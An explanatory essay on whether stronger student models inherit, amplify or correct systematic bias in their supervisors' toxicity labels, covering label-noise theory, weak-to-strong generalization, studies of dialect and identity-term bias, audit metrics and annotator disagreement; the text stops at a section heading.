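# Do stronger models amplify or correct systematic bias in their supervisors' labels?

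## How does systematic bias in labels differ from random error?

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples that come with answers, called labels. For instance, a company that wants to detect toxic comments might pay people to label several thousand comments "toxic" or "harmless", then train a model to reproduce those labels. The *supervisor* is the person or model that supplies the labels, and the *student* is the model that learns from them. A supervisor model is sometimes weaker than its student.

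A supervisor's label is wrong when it differs from the *target label*, the label the supervisor should have given under the task's own definition. (Some researchers doubt that every comment has a target label, but we assume for now that it does.) An annotator who occasionally clicks the wrong button produces *random label noise*, errors that nobody could predict from the comment. An annotator who hears hostility in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans, produces *systematic bias*, errors that follow a feature of the input. Toxicity labels have shown this pattern for AAE and for identity terms, words such as "gay" or "Muslim" that name a social group. A student model can learn systematic errors because it can learn to recognise the feature they follow, such as a dialect, whereas random errors have no pattern to learn. So a stronger student might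 correct its supervisor's bias, or it might reproduce the bias more exactly.

Researchers use "stronger" in several senses. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) ranks OpenAI's language models by the amount of computation used in pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. These amounts span seven orders of magnitude. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) varies the number of layers in an image classifier, the width of each layer and the strength of the penalty that keeps its parameters small. In the theoretical paper *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the stronger model has more features of each input to work with. "Stronger" can also mean more accurate on the task. A model that is stronger in one of these senses is usually stronger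 in the others, but it need not be.

### How errors vary from input to input

The useful quantity is the error rate at an input x:

P(given label ≠ target label | x)

This is how often the supervisor mislabels posts like x. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) sorts label errors by what this rate depends on. With uniform noise, every post has the same chance of a wrong label, say 10%. With class-dependent noise, the rate depends only on the true label. A supervisor might miss 30% of toxic posts and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, regardless of who wrote them or how. With input-dependent noise, the rate can differ from one post to the next, just as people mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones.

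Bias against a dialect is input-dependent. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) model this kind of bias simply, with an error rate that depends on the target label and the group. In one of their examples, every label for group A is right, while 70% of group B's negative cases are labeled positive. Researchers call all such errors "noise", even when they are perfectly regular. Burns and colleagues observed that the errors in weak models' labels also depend on the input, which makes them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

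Class-dependent noise falls between uniform noise and systematic bias. It singles out no group, but it can still mislead a student about borderline posts. Take a kind of post that is toxic 60% of the time. Under uniform 10% noise, 58% of such posts are labeled "toxic" (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), so the majority label is still right. Under the class-dependent supervisor above, only 44% are (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4), and the student learns to let them through. For posts that are plainly toxic or plainly harmless, the shift is too small to change the majority label. Someone who knew the two error rates could undo the shift, but *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) concludes that a learner who does not know them cannot learn the Bayes classifier from the noisy labels.

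### The same thousand mistakes, made in two ways

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 2,000 are toxic and 8,000 are harmless, and 1,000 of the harmless posts are in one dialect. A careless supervisor that mislabels 1,000 posts at random is 90% accurate. So is a prejudiced supervisor that marks all 1,000 harmless posts in the dialect as toxic and labels the rest correctly.

The careless supervisor still labels about 900 of the 1,000 harmless dialect posts "harmless". Any other batch of similar posts shows the same nine-to-one majority, because the errors fall everywhere alike. A student that gives each kind of post its most common label therefore arrives at the target labels, provided it sees enough posts of each kind. It does not need many. Among five near-identical posts, a 10% error rate makes the majority wrong about 0.9% of the time; among 25, less than once in a million. (A large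 network can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them, which complicates things in practice.)

The prejudiced supervisor leaves no such majority, because it labels all 1,000 dialect posts "toxic". The rule that best fits its labels is "toxic if hostile, or if in the dialect", and more labels from the same supervisor only reinforce that rule. Even a stronger student cannot detect the prejudice from the posts and labels alone. Suppose those 1,000 posts really were toxic and the supervisor made no errors. The 10,000 labelled posts would be exactly the same, so a learning procedure could not distinguish the two cases, and whatever answer it gave for a dialect post would be wrong in one of them. To favour one case over the other, the student needs information from outside these labels, such as a few target labels or knowledge from pretraining about what such posts mean.

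Testing can also hide the problem. On new posts labelled by the prejudiced supervisor, a student that has learned the prejudice scores 100%, while one that answers correctly scores 90%. If "stronger" means more accurate, accuracy should be measured against target labels.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, put this contrast into theorems. Their central quantity, relative signal strength, measures how clearly the noisy labels point to the right answer at a given input. With two possible labels it is

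(share of noisy labels that are "toxic" − ½) ÷ (share of target labels that are "toxic" − ½)

or zero if that comes out negative. For a harmless dialect post under the careless supervisor it is (0.1 − 0.5) ÷ (0 − 0.5) = 0.8. Under the prejudiced supervisor the fraction is −1, so the signal strength is zero. Where the signal is positive, more data brings the student to the target, only more slowly when the signal is weak. Where it is zero, more data does not help. If zero-signal inputs make up a share ε of the total and there are K possible labels, no method that relies on noisy labels alone can guarantee an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K. In the example ε is 10% and K is 2, which puts the floor at 5 percentage points. Flipping a coin on every dialect post would reach it, if the student somehow knew which posts to doubt. A student that simply fits the labels loses the full 10.

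With two labels, the most common label at an input is wrong only if the error rate there passes 50%. At the 70% in Wang and colleagues' example, it is wrong, and the student learns the bias. If a supervisor instead flagged a random 30% of harmless dialect posts, the bias would still be systematic, since the dialect raises the error rate, but the most common label would be "harmless" and the student could remove the bias without outside help. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved a general version of this in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. If the error rate varies from input to input but always stays below one half, and is the same for both target labels at any given input, then the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the target labels.

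I would not lean on this too heavily in practice.

The result applies to a student that flags a post when the estimated chance of toxicity passes 50%. A platform that flags at 25% would flag all of those harmless dialect posts, because a student that has learned the labels faithfully gives each one a 30% chance. The supervisor's error rate must also stay below 50% on each input, and a group average can hide inputs where it doesn't. If the 30% of harmless dialect posts that the supervisor mislabels are exactly the ones that contain a particular word, the error rate is 100% on those posts and zero on the rest, and the student learns to flag harmless dialect posts that contain the word.

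Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, dropped Menon and colleagues' condition that the noise rate be the same for both target labels. They found a lower bound on the error, proportional to the amount of noise, and concluded that learning from noisy labels in this setting is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions. That is a worst-case result, and errors in real labels can do less harm. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. In the worst version, about 40% of the labels were wrong, but by their estimate the most common label for each image was wrong for at most 4% of the images. Photographs of everyday objects give people little occasion for prejudice, though, and there is no particular reason to expect such a favourable ratio for toxicity labels.

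A supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its errors are random or systematic. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug raised the log-odds of an adverse event by 1.0, then estimated that effect from imperfect labels. An annotator that flipped 15% of labels at random gave an estimate of 0.62. An annotator with 93.6% accuracy that mostly missed events among treated patients gave 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy that mostly missed them among untreated patients gave 1.43. The random annotator was the least accurate, but its estimate was the closest to the true effect. That estimate was still too low. As Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, random error weakens the associations a researcher finds, while systematic error pushes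 them in a particular direction.

### Guessing how a neighbourhood voted

It is hard to split a toxicity annotator's errors into these parts, because the target labels also come from people's judgments. Election results provide a target that doesn't depend on annotators. In March 2021, *The New York Times* ran a quiz that showed readers Google Street View images and asked whether the neighbourhood had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. *Trucks Don't Mean Trump* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared 16,135,392 of these guesses, on 10,000 images, with the actual results.

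Their method uses three accuracies, all measured on 2,000 held-out images. Individual guesses were right 62.7% of the time, and the majority guess for each image was right 70.7% of the time. The third accuracy, about 75.2%, is an estimate of the best anyone could do from the picture. To get it, the researchers trained a neural network on 52,025 other Street View images with known results and combined its predictions with the share of readers who guessed Trump.

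The differences between these figures divide the readers' error into three parts. Disagreement between readers who saw the same image, which the researchers call variance, accounted for 8.0 points. Another 4.5 points came from bias, the error that remains in the majority guess but that a better reading of the image would avoid. They call the remaining 24.8 points noise, meaning error that nobody could avoid from the image alone. Random label noise, in the sense of inconsistent labelling, corresponds to their variance, not their noise. Asking more readers about each image would remove the variance but not the bias.

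Some of the bias can be traced to visible features of the images. The researchers picked out 21 images for which their model estimated a chance of a Trump majority below 20%, but more than 60% of readers guessed Trump. Only 19% of those neighbourhoods had voted for Trump. Pickup trucks appeared in 71% of the 21 images, against 41% of a random sample, and all 21 showed wide stretches of open sky. Readers did not make the opposite mistake to the same degree on any image.

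A student could learn these habits easily. When the researchers trained a network to predict the share of readers guessing Trump, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the real shares. For a network trained to predict the actual vote margin, the correlation was 0.67. The researchers did not find this surprising, since a guess depends almost entirely on the image and a vote does not. The gap is still a concern for anyone who trains models on human judgement, because the readers' opinions, including those about trucks, were easier to predict than the truth.

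The 4.5 points are a lower bound, because if the estimated optimum falls short of the true one, some bias is counted as noise. The readers chose to take the quiz, so they may not resemble other people, let alone paid annotators. The study shows that bias can be separated from noise when the target is known, but it does not measure the proportions of each in toxicity labels.

### Inheritance, amplification and correction

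For toxicity labels, the *bias gap* is the rate at which a supervisor or student flags harmless posts from one group, minus the rate for other harmless posts. A supervisor that flags 20% of harmless AAE posts and 10% of other harmless posts has a bias gap of 10 percentage points. Dividing the student's gap by the supervisor's shows whether the bias grew or shrank in training.

| | Harmless AAE posts flagged | Other harmless posts flagged | Bias gap | Ratio to supervisor's gap | Result |
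|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 20% | 10% | 10 points | | |
| Student A | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 1.0 | Inheritance |
| Student B | 25% | 10% | 15 points | 1.5 | Amplification |
| Student C | 12% | 10% | 2 points | 0.2 | Correction |

A ratio below 1 counts as correction only if the student's answers have moved closer to the target labels. A student that flags 30% of harmless AAE posts and 28% of the others also has a gap of 2 points, but it is worse for both groups. A student that flags 5% and 15% is biased in the opposite direction from the supervisor. *Override* is the wider term for any departure from the supervisor's bias, whether towards the target labels or towards a bias of the student's own. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the supervisor's gap is close to zero.

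Hall and colleagues made a similar comparison but subtracted instead of dividing. Their measure is zero when a model's predictions are exactly as biased as the dataset's labels, positive when the model amplifies the bias, and negative when it reduces it. They warn that zero does not mean unbiased. Their labels were correct, and the bias was in how often a group of images coincided with a class, so their results are only indirect evidence about wrong labels.

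A student can become more accurate without narrowing the gap. In the example of 10,000 posts, with AAE as the dialect, the supervisor in the table wrongly flags 200 harmless AAE posts and 700 other harmless posts. If it also misses 600 of the 2,000 toxic posts, it makes 1,500 errors and is 85% accurate. A student that flags the same share of harmless posts but misses only 100 toxic ones is 90% accurate, with the same gap of 10 points. Another student might flag 12% of harmless AAE posts and 2% of the others while missing 600 toxic posts. Its accuracy is 91.4% and its gap is still 10 points. But it is six times as likely to flag a harmless AAE post as another harmless post, while the supervisor was only twice as likely, so the two rates are worth checking as well as the gap.

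The standard measure of success when a weak model supervises a strong one has the same limitation. Burns and colleagues use the term *weak-to-strong generalization* for cases where a stronger student, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, outperforms that supervisor. They fine-tune a small model on target labels and use its predictions on new examples to train a large model. They also train a second copy of the large model on target labels, and its score serves as the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a formula, is (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor), where each term is a performance score. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it matches the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 85%, the student 90% and the ceiling is 95%, PGR is 0.5, even though the bias gap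 in that example has not changed.

Much of the work on weak-to-strong training assumes clean task data, as *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out, but in practice the weak supervisor and the unlabelled examples often carry systematic biases, some of them tied to demographic factors. A supervisor's accuracy alone does not determine which errors the student will inherit. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student learns the supervisors' largest error if it can represent that error; otherwise, training filters it out. The paper also constructs two worlds with identical unlabelled data, where the student does better than a given supervisor in one and worse in the other, so telling the worlds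 apart requires some target labels. The proofs concern linear students, and the figures will not carry over to a fine-tuned language model. The need for target labels does carry over, because calculating a bias gap or a PGR requires them.

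## What systematic biases have been found in toxicity labels?

Most of what researchers know about bias in toxicity labels comes from studies published between 2017 and 2022, which examined hand-labelled English tweets and Wikipedia comments and trained small classifiers on the labels. Those classifiers are now outdated, although *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 language models also rate text in African American English (AAE) as more toxic. The findings about the labels are less dated, because human supervisors' mistakes do not depend on which model is trained on their labels.

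### Tweets in African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets that many researchers used to train classifiers. Crowdworkers had sorted the 24,783 tweets in the Davidson set into "hate speech", "offensive" and "none", and the roughly 100,000 in the Founta set into "hateful", "abusive", "spam" and "none". Sap and colleagues ran every tweet through a dialect detector, a statistical model that estimates how likely a tweet is to be in African American English (AAE).

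The detector's estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson set and 0.36 with "abusive" in the Founta set. To check whether a few words were responsible, the researchers recalculated the correlations without the tweets containing each word in turn. Nearly all of the correlations remained. The exception was the correlation with "hateful" in the Founta set, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing the "-a" spelling of the n-word.

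They then trained a small neural network on each set and tested it on held-out tweets from the same set. Of the AAE tweets that annotators had not labelled "offensive", the Davidson classifier called 46.3% offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English, the detector's category for language typical of mostly white neighbourhoods. The Founta classifier wrongly called 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned tweets abusive.

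The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE tweets (94.3%) than on white-aligned ones (87.5%) because annotators had labelled almost all the AAE tweets "offensive", so a classifier could do well by calling nearly everything in AAE offensive. The published figures imply that at most 12.3% of the AAE tweets were not labelled offensive, since the classifier got 46.3% of those wrong and its errors of all kinds came to only 5.7% of AAE tweets.

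These false-positive rates take the annotators' labels as correct, so they probably understate the problem. If annotators wrongly flagged 20% of harmless AAE tweets and the classifier copied 95% of those mistakes, its real false-positive rate would be about 56%, not 46%. However, "not offensive" includes tweets that annotators labelled "hate speech", so some of the 46.3% may come from confusion between two kinds of toxicity, which would overstate the problem.

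Thomas Davidson, who had led the work on the Davidson set, then carried out a wider audit with Bhattacharya and Weber, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They trained a simple word-count classifier on each of five sets of labelled tweets, then ran all five classifiers on new tweets from users who wrote mostly AAE-like language and users who wrote mostly white-aligned language. The table shows the category each classifier assigned most often to AAE-like tweets, excluding "none" and its equivalents.

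| Who labelled the training tweets | Category | AAE-like tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, with an outside reviewer | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Crowdworkers (Davidson set) | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowdworkers (Founta set) | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

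The activists' labels led to a ratio of 2.0, so choosing annotators who care about discrimination did not prevent the disparity.

Some of the difference could come from vocabulary. The "-a" spelling of the n-word appeared in 2.25% of the AAE-like tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained it, and reported that the disparities mostly shrank but persisted. For the two crowdworker sets, the remaining disparity was in the category assigned. The Davidson classifier labelled AAE-like tweets "hate speech" less often than white-aligned ones (57.8% against 64.5%) and "offensive" more often (41.8% against 34.7%). It put 99.6% of the AAE-like tweets and 99.2% of the white-aligned ones in one of these two categories. The classifier was penalising the word itself, and this mostly affected AAE users because they used it fifteen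 times as often.

Differences in vocabulary do not fully explain the disparity. Among tweets containing the same word, the classifier trained on the first dataset in the table still flagged 14.7% of AAE-like tweets as sexist, compared with 10.0% of white-aligned tweets.

### Where the patterns come from

Toxicity labels can correlate with a dialect or an identity term because annotators misjudge the text, because they lack context that would have changed their answer, or because of how researchers chose the texts. The cause matters for a stronger student model because it determines whether the labels are wrong.

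The choice of texts can create a bias even if every label is right. At most about 3% of tweets are toxic, according to the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022), so researchers rarely label a random sample and instead search for words that often appear in abuse. The Davidson set began with a public list of hate-speech terms, some of which are common in everyday AAE, so the search brought in a disproportionate number of AAE tweets.

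*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem with identity terms. Classifiers trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments in the test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training set, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%), so "toxic" would be the best guess for a student model that uses only that word.

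Those labels could all be correct, since people do use "gay" as an insult. The problem is a spurious correlation, which holds in the training data but is not part of the task. To check the cause, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms and were nearly all harmless. This reduced the differences in false-positive rate between terms by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages did not reduce them.

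A student model could avoid this bias by using the rest of the sentence, because the labels are correct and doing so would help it predict them. If annotators had labelled "I am a gay man" toxic, using the rest of the sentence would only help the student learn their mistake.

Sap and colleagues isolated annotators' judgement by keeping the tweets the same and changing what annotators knew about them. They collected new labels for 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta sets, with five annotators per tweet. A control group saw only the text, a second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. Annotators said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time in the control group, 33.1% when they knew the dialect and 30.1% when they knew the likely race. Only the information about race made a statistically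 significant difference to whether annotators said the tweet offended them personally.

The experiment shows that identical text can receive different labels, but not which labels are right. The informed groups also read in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, which hinted at the answer. Some annotators may have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. About three quarters of the annotators were white.

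*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) looked for the beliefs behind such judgements. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts: five anti-Black posts, five AAE posts without swearing and five posts with swearing. They also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs. Participants who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57). They also rated the AAE posts as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Nothing the researchers measured predicted how *offensive* people found the AAE posts, and Black and white participants gave similar ratings.

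A second study had 173 people rate 571 posts, and this time the AAE posts could contain swearing and slurs. More conservative participants rated the AAE posts as somewhat more offensive and more racist. The link between participants' racist beliefs and their offensiveness ratings fell just short of statistical significance, and the study found no link between those beliefs and the racism ratings.

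Later papers often cite this work for the claim that people with racist beliefs rate AAE as more toxic. The evidence for that claim is weak, much weaker than the evidence that they overlook anti-Black posts. Removing these annotators would probably do little to reduce bias against AAE. But the annotators could still be biased despite the weak correlations, because a penalty they all applied equally would not show up as a difference between them.

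Annotators who see only the text sometimes cannot know whether it is toxic. A reclaimed slur, one that its former targets now use among themselves, may be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another. If a short greeting containing such a slur is friendly nine times in ten, an annotator who always labels it "harmless" will be wrong 10% of the time, and one who always labels it "toxic" will be wrong 90% of the time. A student trained on the second annotator's labels could learn to answer "harmless" if it had other information about how people use the phrase. But no student could eliminate the remaining 10% of errors without knowing who was speaking to whom.

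In other cases the sentence contains the needed context, but the classifier fails to use it. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues with sentences such as "We fought hard for queer rights." Four classifiers correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. They handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained many examples of harmless swearing but few of reclaimed slurs.

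### How an audit works

The simplest way to audit a classifier is to write the test sentences. Dixon and colleagues wrote templates with a blank for an identity term, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all ___" (toxic). Filling the blanks with about 50 terms gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then calculated the share of harmless sentences that the classifier flagged for each term and compared it with the overall share. To summarise the result, they added up the differences:

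Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

Here FPR is the false-positive rate over all the sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate for those with the term t. If the overall rate is 10%, and the rate is 30% for "gay" and 5% for "straight", these two terms contribute 20 and 5 percentage points. The target labels are reliable because the researchers choose them in advance, but the sentences are much simpler than what people post.

Another method starts with an existing sentence and swaps one term for another. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless. Even changing a person's name can change the score. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), "I hate Rihanna" had a toxicity score of 0.69, and the same sentence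 with Justin Timberlake's name scored 0.90.

Swapping requires no labels, but when two scores differ, it doesn't show which one is wrong. It also works better for identity terms than for dialect, because converting an AAE sentence into another variety of English requires rewriting much of it, and the new version may differ in tone as well as dialect.

To measure the bias gap on real posts, an auditor needs to know each post's group and target label. The auditor excludes the toxic posts, picks a threshold score above which the classifier flags a post, and compares the share of harmless posts flagged in each group. The choice of threshold can greatly change the result. If every harmless AAE post scores 0.4 and every other harmless post scores 0.2, the gap is zero at a threshold of 0.5 and 100 percentage points at a threshold of 0.3.

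*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) avoids choosing a threshold by comparing pairs of posts. It uses the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The paper calculates the AUC three times for each group, drawing the posts from a different subset of the data each time.

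| Measure | Toxic posts from | Harmless posts from | What a low value indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | The group | The group | Toxic and harmless posts are hard to tell apart within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Everyone else | The group | The group's harmless posts are at risk of being flagged |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | The group | Everyone else | The group's toxic posts are at risk of being missed |

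Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Among template sentences containing the word "homosexual", its first version separated toxic from harmless ones almost perfectly, with a subgroup AUC of 0.98. But its BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The BPSN AUC was 0.91 in a later version, which Jigsaw had trained on additional harmless text.

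Scores can be shifted even when the AUC is good. For "gay", the BPSN AUC improved from 0.57 to 0.84 between the two versions. But the average equality gap, which compares harmless sentences only with other harmless sentences, barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.47 on a scale that ends at 0.5. In the later version, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than a harmless sentence without it about 97% of the time, so a site with a low threshold would still have flagged more of the sentences with it.

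They repeated the tests on real comments from a set of 1.8 million labelled by crowdworkers, and found larger differences between groups than they had with the templates. These tests assume that the crowdworkers' labels are correct. The crowdworkers labelled 28.4% of comments about homosexuality as toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. Some of that difference surely reflects real attacks on gay people, but the tests would miss any part that reflects the crowdworkers' own bias.

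### What the dialect detector picks up

The findings on AAE are open to a serious objection, because researchers used a detector to infer the dialect of most of these tweets instead of asking the people who wrote them. If the detector tends to pick out tweets with a lot of swearing, and classifiers flag the swearing, the result could look like a penalty on dialect.

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built the detector from 59.2 million tweets with location data. They looked up the racial make-up of the small census area each tweet came from (typically 600 to 3,000 people) and averaged the figures for each user. They then trained a statistical model to learn one vocabulary for each of four census categories, assuming that users' language roughly follows the make-up of their neighbourhood but can change from tweet to tweet. The model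 estimates what share of a tweet's words came from each vocabulary, and researchers commonly count a tweet as AAE if the African American share is at least 80%.

The vocabulary does contain real AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't", 30 were at least as common in that vocabulary as in the rest of the model. The habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as common in tweets from users with a high AAE score as in the white-aligned tweets.

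The detector is much less reliable as a guide to race. In Sap and colleagues' data, its estimate correlated at only 0.21 with whether authors described themselves as African American. A weak correlation is partly to be expected, since many African Americans do not write in AAE online and some other people do. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) also explains that a tweet can score high because of its words or because of where its author lives.

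Mistakes by the detector can make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose a classifier flags 40% of harmless AAE posts and 20% of other harmless posts. If the detector puts a random quarter of each sample in the wrong group, the rates become 35% and 25%, and the measured gap is 10 points instead of 20. But Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that the detector may rely on some of the same words that annotators associate with abuse. Mistakes of that kind are not random and would make the gap look too large.

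The measured gap also depends on the cut-off for counting a tweet as AAE. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) counted tweets as AAE if they scored at least 0.6. In one dataset, annotators had labelled 94% of these tweets toxic, compared with 36% of other tweets. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) sometimes assigned each tweet its most probable dialect instead. A higher cut-off selects tweets with more vocabulary typical of AAE, so gaps from different studies are not directly comparable.

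Then there is the question of how many tweets in each group really are toxic. The large collections of new tweets in these audits came without toxicity labels. Sap and colleagues assumed that tweets are equally toxic on average in both dialects, and said that testing this would take a deep understanding of social norms. To read the share of flagged tweets as a false-positive rate, an auditor has to go further and assume that *every* tweet is harmless. In fact, if a share t of the tweets is toxic,

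share flagged = t × (share of toxic tweets caught) + (1 − t) × (false-positive rate)

The Davidson classifier flagged 17.3% of AAE-like tweets as offensive and 6.5% of white-aligned ones. Suppose that 5% of the AAE-like tweets and 2% of the white-aligned ones really were offensive, and that the classifier caught them all. The false-positive rates would then be 12.9% and 4.6%, a gap of 8.4 points. For the two rates to be equal, at least 11.6% of the AAE-like tweets would have to be offensive, even if none of the white-aligned ones were. Founta et al. estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. "Offensive" is a broader category, but a difference in real toxicity seems unlikely to explain the whole disparity.

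Studies that don't use the detector have had more mixed results. When Sap and colleagues used authors' self-reported race, the Davidson classifier's average probability of "offensive" was 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors, a ratio of 1.5, compared with 2.1 when they used the detector. The ratio may be smaller because the detector exaggerates the disparity, or because many of the African American authors' tweets were not in AAE. Garg, Masud and colleagues also cite a study by Huang and colleagues, whose data include each author's race, inferred from their Twitter profile. In those tweets, the "-a" spelling of the n-word was more closely associated with white authors, the reverse of Davidson and colleagues' finding. But the tweets came from datasets built for toxicity research, so they may not represent how either group usually writes.

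Another approach is to compare texts on similar subjects. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) tested six tools on tweets, YouTube comments and transcripts of spoken interviews. Most of the tools were still biased against AAE expressions after statistical controls for grammar, types of words and meaning.

The objection applies least to the experiment in which annotators were told a tweet's dialect. All three groups rated the same tweets, so a difference in real toxicity cannot explain the fall of 9 to 12 points in the share of "yes" answers. That fall still does not measure the annotators' bias gap, because measuring the gap would require target labels that do not come from the same kind of annotator. Davidson and colleagues likewise concluded that a thorough test needs reliable labels for both abuse and race.

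## When annotators disagree, which labels count as biased?

A student corrects its supervisor's bias only if its answers move closer to the target labels, but people disagree about the target labels for toxicity. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that, on average, more than a third of annotators disagree with any decision to call a comment toxic, even after adjusting for careless labelling. If a classifier's score accounts for people outside the majority, its AUC drops from 0.95, an almost perfect ranking, to 0.73.

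The traditional view is that each post has one right label and that annotators who disagree with it have made mistakes. Majority voting is usually based on this view, and so is a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes. The method estimates the labels from the votes, scores each annotator against those estimates, and then estimates the labels again with more weight on annotators with high scores. It repeats the scoring and estimating until the estimates stop changing.

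A written policy can also determine the correct label. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply the guidelines instead of their own views. They think there is no objective truth about what is hateful, but a company that enforces rules still needs labels that follow them.

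Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that if a statement may harm a group, members of that group are usually well placed to judge it, because the group would suffer the harm and its members probably have the most relevant experience. Being affected gives people a claim to be heard, but it is experience that makes them more likely to be right. As an example of relevant experience, they cite a study of gang-related tweets in which people who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements than other annotators.

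The target could also be the spread of opinion itself. If 40% of people find a post toxic, the right label is "40%", and labeling it "harmless" loses information. Röttger and colleagues call this descriptive annotation and compare it to a survey. They consider it neither better nor worse than applying a policy, but they warn that a dataset has no clear use if its creators never chose between the two. Gordon and colleagues argue that a classifier must still make one decision per comment, so its developers should state openly whose views count.

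### How a majority vote hides a consistent minority

Suppose a friendly greeting contains a reclaimed slur. Four fifths of the annotators always label it "toxic". The other fifth, who belong to the community that uses the greeting, always label it "harmless". Nobody ever clicks the wrong button. Three annotators, drawn at random, label each post, and the majority decides. The chance that a post ends up "harmless" is the chance of drawing at least two people from the minority:

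3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

Of 1,000 posts with the greeting, about 104 are therefore labelled "harmless" and 896 "toxic". The label depends on which annotators saw the post, so nothing in the text distinguishes the 104 from the rest. For training a student model, this is equivalent to about 10% random label noise. A student that gives each kind of post its most common label will flag all 1,000 as toxic.

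Quality checks can make this worse. On these posts, annotators in the minority agree with the final label only 36% of the time, and those in the majority 96% of the time, so a company that dismissed its "unreliable" annotators would dismiss the minority. Hiring more annotators from the same pool wouldn't help. With 25 per post instead of three, fewer than one post in a thousand would be labelled "harmless", and the labels would seem to have almost no noise.

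Davani and colleagues describe the same problem in hate speech data, where two sentences with the same phrase can get opposite labels because different people voted on them. The pattern becomes visible again if the dataset records who gave each label.

### Giving annotators a rule

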